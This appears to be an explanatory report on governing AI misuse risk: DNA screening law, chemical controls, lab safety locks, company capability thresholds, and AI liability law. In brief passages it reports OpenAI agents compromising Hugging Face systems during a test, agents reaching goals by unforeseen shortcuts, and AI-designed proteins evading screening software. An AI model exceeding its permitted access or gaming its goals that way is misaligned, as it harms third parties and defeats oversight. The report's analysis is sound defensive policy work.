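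Releasing a model in stages gives its developer time to notice problems. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, and looked for misuse between steps. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot offered that model on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Willison mentions no safety reason for the delay. Twelve days is too short for a serious study of misuse, and even a longer hosted stage would mostly show how people use the unaltered model. Giving the weights to vetted testers first would be more informative, though each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

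Testers can look for the worst that an altered model can do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was at most slightly better than open models already available. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

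This is the most directly useful of the four safeguards because it tests the model that attackers could have. But the result holds only for the methods the testers tried and the tools available at the time. Two years later, someone may find a better way to alter the same weights, or connect them to software that did not exist at the time of the test.

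## Controls on DNA orders, materials and laboratories

Someone who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model still needs materials, equipment or another person's services to make a biological or chemical weapon. Suppliers can check who is buying, and governments can license and inspect, whichever model the person used and whatever they learned from it.

In the five-step project described earlier, AI raised the chance of success from 3.1% to 10.1%. Suppose a control on materials cuts the chance of success at one of the steps AI doesn't help with from 50% to 5%. The overall chance would then fall to 0.3% without AI and 1.0% with it. The control divides the chance by ten either way, so people have reason to support it whether or not they think AI helps much.

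Physical steps may also become relatively more important as AI improves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that as the cost of producing ideas approaches zero, the bottleneck in science shifts to the money and equipment needed to test them. The paper is about discovery, but a would-be attacker with unlimited advice would face the same bottleneck.

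GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to US lawmakers, calls the evidence on AI and present biological threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for checking DNA orders does not depend on any particular view of AI. The letter's 69 signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology. AI companies have something to gain when the duty to check orders falls on a different industry, but scientists and governments were arguing for these checks long before chatbots existed.

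### How DNA screening works

Biologists order synthetic DNA and RNA (together called nucleic acids) online to develop vaccines, diagnose disease and study genes. In 2002 researchers reported making poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which meant that locking up samples of dangerous viruses was no longer enough to control access to them. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private developers wrote the first screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s.

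A supplier that screens DNA orders confirms that the customer and their institution exist and have a plausible use for the order. It also runs software that compares the requested sequence with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks at what the sequence does and may question the customer. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or tells the authorities.

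Each check helps suppliers interpret the other. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but the same order from someone with no laboratory would be alarming. The open letter also asks suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source even if the checks missed it.

Much of this began as voluntary practice. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how industry leaders formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. Many of the largest suppliers screen orders, but they pay for software and specialists that less careful competitors can do without.

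Screening DNA orders costs a large supplier a modest amount. Suppose a supplier receives 200,000 orders a year and its software flags 1% of them. If a specialist at $100 an hour spends half an hour on each of the 2,000 flagged orders, the reviews cost $100,000 a year, or 50 cents per order received. A small supplier with 2,000 orders would have only 20 to review, but would still need the software and someone qualified to interpret its results.

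Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for honest customers to buy. They add that public policies and disclosures should not reveal which supplier is weakest, because a malicious buyer would look for it. Withholding these details makes it harder for outsiders to judge progress.

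### The law in the United States

The US health department issued voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010. In April 2024 the White House went further with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which arose from President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes its main requirement, that scientists with federal life sciences funding buy from suppliers that followed the framework. It relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

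President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages and come fully into force in October 2027.

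To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with software that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers. The health department will work with the agriculture department to keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

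The penalties are much heavier than before. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from federal grants, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchases centrally, but severe penalties for honest mistakes could make researchers slow to order anything unusual.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes three American specialists on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a great deal of extra work for university biosafety staff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many tools,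 and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The policy's main limit is that it applies only through federal research funding. NTI points out that the policy encourages screening of all orders but cannot require screening for privately funded work, and that a later administration could change the policy. Congress could pass a law covering the whole market, and major American suppliers have endorsed the idea. Their support makes commercial sense because such a law would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip screening.

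The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give the Commerce Department a year to write such rules. They would cover anyone who sells synthetic nucleic acids or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the research. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and those that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem. After that, a court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

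The bill also includes exemptions meant to limit the burden on honest customers. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip the customer check for products that are clearly harmless. These exemptions would save the most effort if they covered the routine orders that make up most of a supplier's business. They would do little for a new company without a record, which would still wait for the full review.

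A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with the Senate bill.

The House has passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029. It directs NIST to develop voluntary standards with industry and adds no new federal mandates, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, reports that the bill would authorise $5 million a year for five years and that it reached a Senate committee on 21 July. Congress would still have to provide the authorised funds separately. All three bills lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

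### Europe and the rest of the world

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding rules for the European Union. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* reports that the proposal includes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesis machines. An advisory group on biosecurity would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The Commission says the safeguards should prevent misuse and "set a level playing field". With one set of rules, suppliers would not face different requirements in each member country, and countries that favor stricter controls would not put their own companies at a disadvantage.

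The Act is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member country once the European Parliament and national governments adopted it. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that ministers agreed in June on a companion law, which does not contain the screening rules.

In voluntary guidance published in October 2024, the United Kingdom asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, and asked buyers to choose suppliers that do so.

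One country's screening rules may spread to others without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt it. A foreign supplier that sells only in its own country would feel little pressure to do so. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. For example, large suppliers might favour requirements that they can easily afford but new competitors cannot.

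### Publishing a weakness without spreading it

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI-redesigned proteins could escape some screening software, and that the software's makers had fixed most of the weakness before publication. The team had to decide how much of its data to release, because the details other scientists needed to check the result and build better screening could also help someone evade it.

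The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. A scientist who wants access has to give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts review the request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer hazardous, and for a successor if IBBIS closes.

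In late 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that two teams leave the methods out of their papers on bird flu. Nobody had a workable system for passing the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and after months of argument both papers appeared in full in 2012. A third-party custodian lets a journal leave such details out of a published paper while still making them available to the people who need them.

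A drawback of tiered release is that most readers of the *Science* paper cannot repeat the whole analysis and have to trust the peer reviewers and the few people with access. The reviewers at IBBIS also have the same trouble judging intent as AI companies do with trusted access. But few people need this material, and most of them work in a specialised field where colleagues can vouch for them, so vetting is much more practical than it is for a chatbot with millions of users.

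### Chemicals

Governments control chemicals under a much older and stronger system. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate. OPCW inspectors oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, and the United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023.

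The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. Members may make the most dangerous ones only in tiny amounts for purposes such as medical research and protection. They must declare larger factories that handle the other listed chemicals and let inspectors visit. The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. Each member must pass criminal laws that apply to people on its territory, since the treaty binds only states.

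The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose. A new toxic molecule designed by an AI system is therefore already illegal as a weapon, even though no list mentions it. Declarations and routine inspections, however, depend largely on the lists, which change slowly. Members agreed on the first additions in November 2019, more than a year and a half after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that the lists did not name. The additions took effect in June 2020.

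The OPCW has begun to study how AI could affect this system. In 2024 it invited research proposals on using AI in its own work, and that October it and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat. Its Scientific Advisory Board then set up a temporary working group on AI, which began work in 2025. AI could bring benefits as well as dangers. For example, software that recognises patterns in chemical measurements could help inspectors identify an unfamiliar substance. The advisers can recommend changes, but only the member states can amend the treaty's lists.

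### Automated and remote laboratories

Controls on laboratories traditionally apply to institutions and the people who work in them. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, describing three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for how they evaluate and report those risks.

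An AI agent that runs laboratory equipment complicates these controls, because the person responsible may be in a different country from the experiment. Under proposed safeguards, a remote laboratory would first verify who is paying and what the project is for, much as a DNA supplier does. Tomašev and colleagues expect research tasks to pass through chains of agents and institutions, so the laboratory at the end of a chain may receive instructions from an agent that acts for another agent. The laboratory would then need to identify a person or organisation responsible for the whole project.

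Rules could also require a person to authorise work before the robots start. Approving every action is unrealistic. If a laboratory ran 2,000 experiments a day and each approval took five minutes, the approvals would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers approving that many requests would probably stop reading them. Under a more practical rule, a qualified person would approve the project and its limits, and the agent would need fresh approval to use a new organism or material, or to run a different kind of experiment.

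Logs would record who requested each experiment, which system planned it, what the robots did and who approved it. King lists complete provenance, a record of how a result came about, among the requirements for AI scientists. Scientists need such records anyway to repeat an experiment or find an error, so this safeguard adds relatively little work. Reviewers can use the logs to see that a project has moved away from its approved plan, but the logs do not stop an experiment. Laboratories have to store them where the agent cannot alter them.

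An independent safety lock is a separate controller that can stop an experiment by blocking forbidden operations, even if the agent or the person directing it keeps requesting them. The lock should be separate because a rule in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it, and agents sometimes reach a goal by means their designers did not foresee. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are particularly good at finding such shortcuts in simulations.

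The new US policy already applies this idea to benchtop DNA synthesisers, which must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Extending it to a general-purpose laboratory is harder, because a synthesiser makes only DNA, whose sequence software can read in advance, while a laboratory mixes, heats, grows and measures many things. Designers could begin by locking the few operations and materials that the laboratory's customers rarely need and that would do the most harm.

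### From lists to functions

Like the older rules on pathogens, DNA screening and chemical inspections depend partly on lists, which miss any danger that nobody has added yet. The Senate bill would speed up additions by creating a procedure to list sequences provisionally, for example based on software that scans new scientific papers. It would also let the public suggest additions under strict confidentiality, because suggesting that a sequence is dangerous can be an information hazard.

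Many researchers want software to judge an ordered sequence by its function in a living thing, as well as by its resemblance to entries on a list. The Senate bill would have NIST study and build prototypes of such "sequence-to-function" models. NTI also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

Function is much harder to judge than resemblance. The same protein may be harmless in one organism and damaging in another, and a prediction may overstate or understate the danger. If function screening flagged 5% of orders instead of 1%, the supplier in the earlier example would have 10,000 reviews a year instead of 2,000, and the cost would rise from 50 cents an order to $2.50. Suppliers could limit the extra reviews by using function screening at first only on orders with ambiguous results from the list-based software.

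A model that accurately predicts harmful functions would also be dual-use, because someone designing sequences could use it to find harmful ones. NIST or an independent body could keep the model on its own servers, limit who may submit sequences and how many, and return only a decision to the supplier. Researchers could first test the model on harmless proteins whose functions laboratories have already measured, to find out how often it is wrong without creating a collection of dangerous examples.

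## Capability thresholds and legal duties

Before releasing a frontier model, its developer has to decide whether the model needs strict filters, user verification or a delayed release. Since 2023 the leading developers have published rules for this decision based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release.

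The developer defines a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon. It then tests each new model, often using a version that rarely refuses requests. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Setting the threshold early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that the danger is acceptable.

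*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, found that 12 of them covered accountability but only eight set conditions for halting development.

### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Only OpenAI's and Google's frameworks also set them for cyberattacks.

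| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice making a known weapon. Critical: an expert could create a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do all the work itself | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does the same for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
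| Anthropic | Known weapons: significant help for people with a basic technical background. New weapons: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | None |
| Google | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add severe harm. A lower level covers significant but not severe harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as someone with a basic technical background, so its High level for weapons is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses the results as a guide to chemistry.

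Anthropic has safeguards against hacking, including filters and its verification programme. But its policy does not state how good at hacking a model must be before such safeguards become compulsory, which is surprising given that the company developed Mythos Preview.

All three companies define at least some of their thresholds relative to a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. Because the baseline is fixed, a large total increase is visible even if each new model adds only a little.

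However, all three take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google counts the weaker safeguards of other public models as a reason to consider its own release less risky. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer influences the standard for all of them.

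### Acting without proof

In 2025, all three companies added protections against biological or chemical misuse without proof that their models were dangerous. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. In July, OpenAI added similar safeguards to ChatGPT agent, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level and also took precautions.

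The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. Otherwise, including when it was uncertain, the company had to apply the stronger safeguards.

The argument for this rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold, and that releasing such a model without safeguards would add a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so safeguards that prevent 80% of it are worth up to $80 million. Proof also takes time: when Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial of mid-2025 models in 2026, newer models were already in use.

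Critics object that a developer may never be able to rule out a danger. If none of 50 novices completes a task, the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would require testing about 3,000 people with no successes, which would cost $37 million at the price per participant of Hong's trial. Every capable model might then need the safeguards permanently, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

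Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. In February it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

This objection is more serious when crossing the threshold triggers heavier restrictions. A filter that refuses one harmless request in 2,000 is a small burden to accept as a precaution against a danger that may not exist. The rule is much harder to defend if it keeps biologists from using a model for months or stops the model's development, so a developer that relies on the rule should have to keep looking for better evidence.

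### Who judges, and who moves the line

Companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer normally make the final decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

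A company can assess itself honestly. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders learned of the lapses because Anthropic chose to publish them, and had to accept its judgement of the risk.

A company can also change a threshold or the safeguards attached to it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, which does not require stealing the weights. That argument is reasonable, but the timing made it look as if the company was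 adjusting the standard to what it could meet.

Something similar happened a year later. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to more closely match the danger it was worried about, and in June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not meet the revised threshold. These dates show why a company should publish its results under both the old wording and the new, though they do not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model.

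### What changed in 2026

Anthropic (2026) made the largest change on 24 February, when it announced a complete rewrite of its policy. The old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

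For known weapons, Anthropic's own promises differ little from what it recommends for all developers, because it still promises to maintain or improve its 2025 safeguards. The difference is larger for new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of models that could help create them be able to argue strongly that even well-funded, expert teams could not misuse or steal the models. Its own plan is to extend its existing safeguards to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats. Anthropic therefore openly promises less than it thinks safety requires. Its commitment to delay covers only models that can automate AI research, and applies if Anthropic has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

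Google, by contrast, added the lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, this was the only update Google did not announce with a press release.

The first public test of a Critical threshold came on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company was already under pressure because its agents had recently compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week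 pause in some training after that incident, which did not involve Astra.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In tests, Astra had refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that its safeguards as a whole were sufficient. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

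The episode is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI acted on a suspicion 25 days before it confirmed the danger, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. But its framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI continued some work under stricter controls while it was still strengthening them. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. OpenAI chose, built and approved the safeguards in less than four weeks.

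### European law

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight models above this threshold are not exempt.

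The Act gives few details, so the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories write a safety framework with levels of risk and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and one that causes a death within ten.

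OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model and order its withdrawal. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

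### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The misuse it covers is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

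Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

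SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, so a company can still choose weak ones. But a company can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These requirements partly address the objection that companies can move their thresholds. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the European code.

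New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and the two list much the same dangers, but New York will give companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

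These rules on the most capable models do not target ordinary fraud or sexual images, which other laws cover. Training computation is easy to measure, but thresholds based on it may miss a small but dangerous model. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, and a specialised biological tool may never come near either threshold.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, and the White House has tried to restrict state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 applies unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides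 it.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and set one national policy. A single standard would spare companies from following up to 50 different ones. But this argument is weak for frontier safety, because the laws in California and New York are so alike. Overriding them without an equivalent federal duty would leave American developers bound mostly by their own promises.

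### When a user commits a crime

A person who uses a model to commit a crime is guilty of the same crime as someone who used any other tool, so a scammer commits fraud whether he or a chatbot wrote the message. US law punishes even failed attempts to make a biological weapon. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man with little technical training of creating malicious software with generative AI and gave him a suspended prison sentence.

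Convicting the developer is much harder. Helping someone commit a crime is itself a crime, but prosecutors generally have to prove that the helper knew about the crime and meant to assist it. A company that knows only that some of its millions of customers are probably criminals does not usually meet that test. In a 2023 civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court similarly held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by giving terrorists the same services as everyone else and failing to remove them.

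Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting may test the limits of this reasoning. When the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced it, he said that prosecutors would have brought murder charges against a person who gave the same advice. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of such a case, which is proving knowledge. A human adviser may know what the advice is for, but prosecutors would have to show that the company knew, even though its employees probably never saw the conversation.

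Civil claims are easier to bring because a victim need not prove that the developer wanted the harm. The victim can argue instead that the company was careless or that its product was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The case settled before a jury could decide them. In misuse cases, a developer can also argue that the criminal's own choice caused the harm, though this defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable.

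A developer's safety tests could count against it in court. A report that a model can help a novice make a weapon is strong evidence that the company foresaw such misuse. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague reports or fewer tests. Laws that require publication reduce this incentive. A court could also treat good safeguards as evidence of reasonable care.

A new European Union directive applies product liability rules to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product and a criminal both contribute to damage, the criminal's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the United States, by contrast, the White House's March recommendations would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models.

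### Written arguments and outside audits

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them of offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Google requires a safety case before most outside releases of a model that has reached one of its main thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write a structured safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as the safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

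Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a worked example for misuse in 2025. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how many malicious users that effort would deter. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a model, and getting past its safeguards takes 50 hours. If one in ten would persist that long and the developer bans half of those in time, five succeed. The developer then has to argue that the harm from those five is acceptable.

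Writing the argument out like this lets readers see where to object. Testers can measure the 50 hours, but nobody has good evidence for the one in ten. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

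Outside auditors could challenge such assumptions. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a lead author of the 2018 forecast of malicious uses, and colleagues proposed frontier AI audits with four levels of assurance. These range from a short examination to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not require them. The European code asks for independent evaluators in many cases, but it makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

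Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on business from it or similar companies. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish any disagreements with it. This review is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Crossing a weapons threshold alone does not make the review compulsory.

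The company could extend the requirement to both weapons thresholds, but it would need reviewers with the right expertise and permission to see sensitive biological results. Few organisations have both, and many of those that do already work for the developers. Governments could pay for some audits and choose the auditors, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a critical report.
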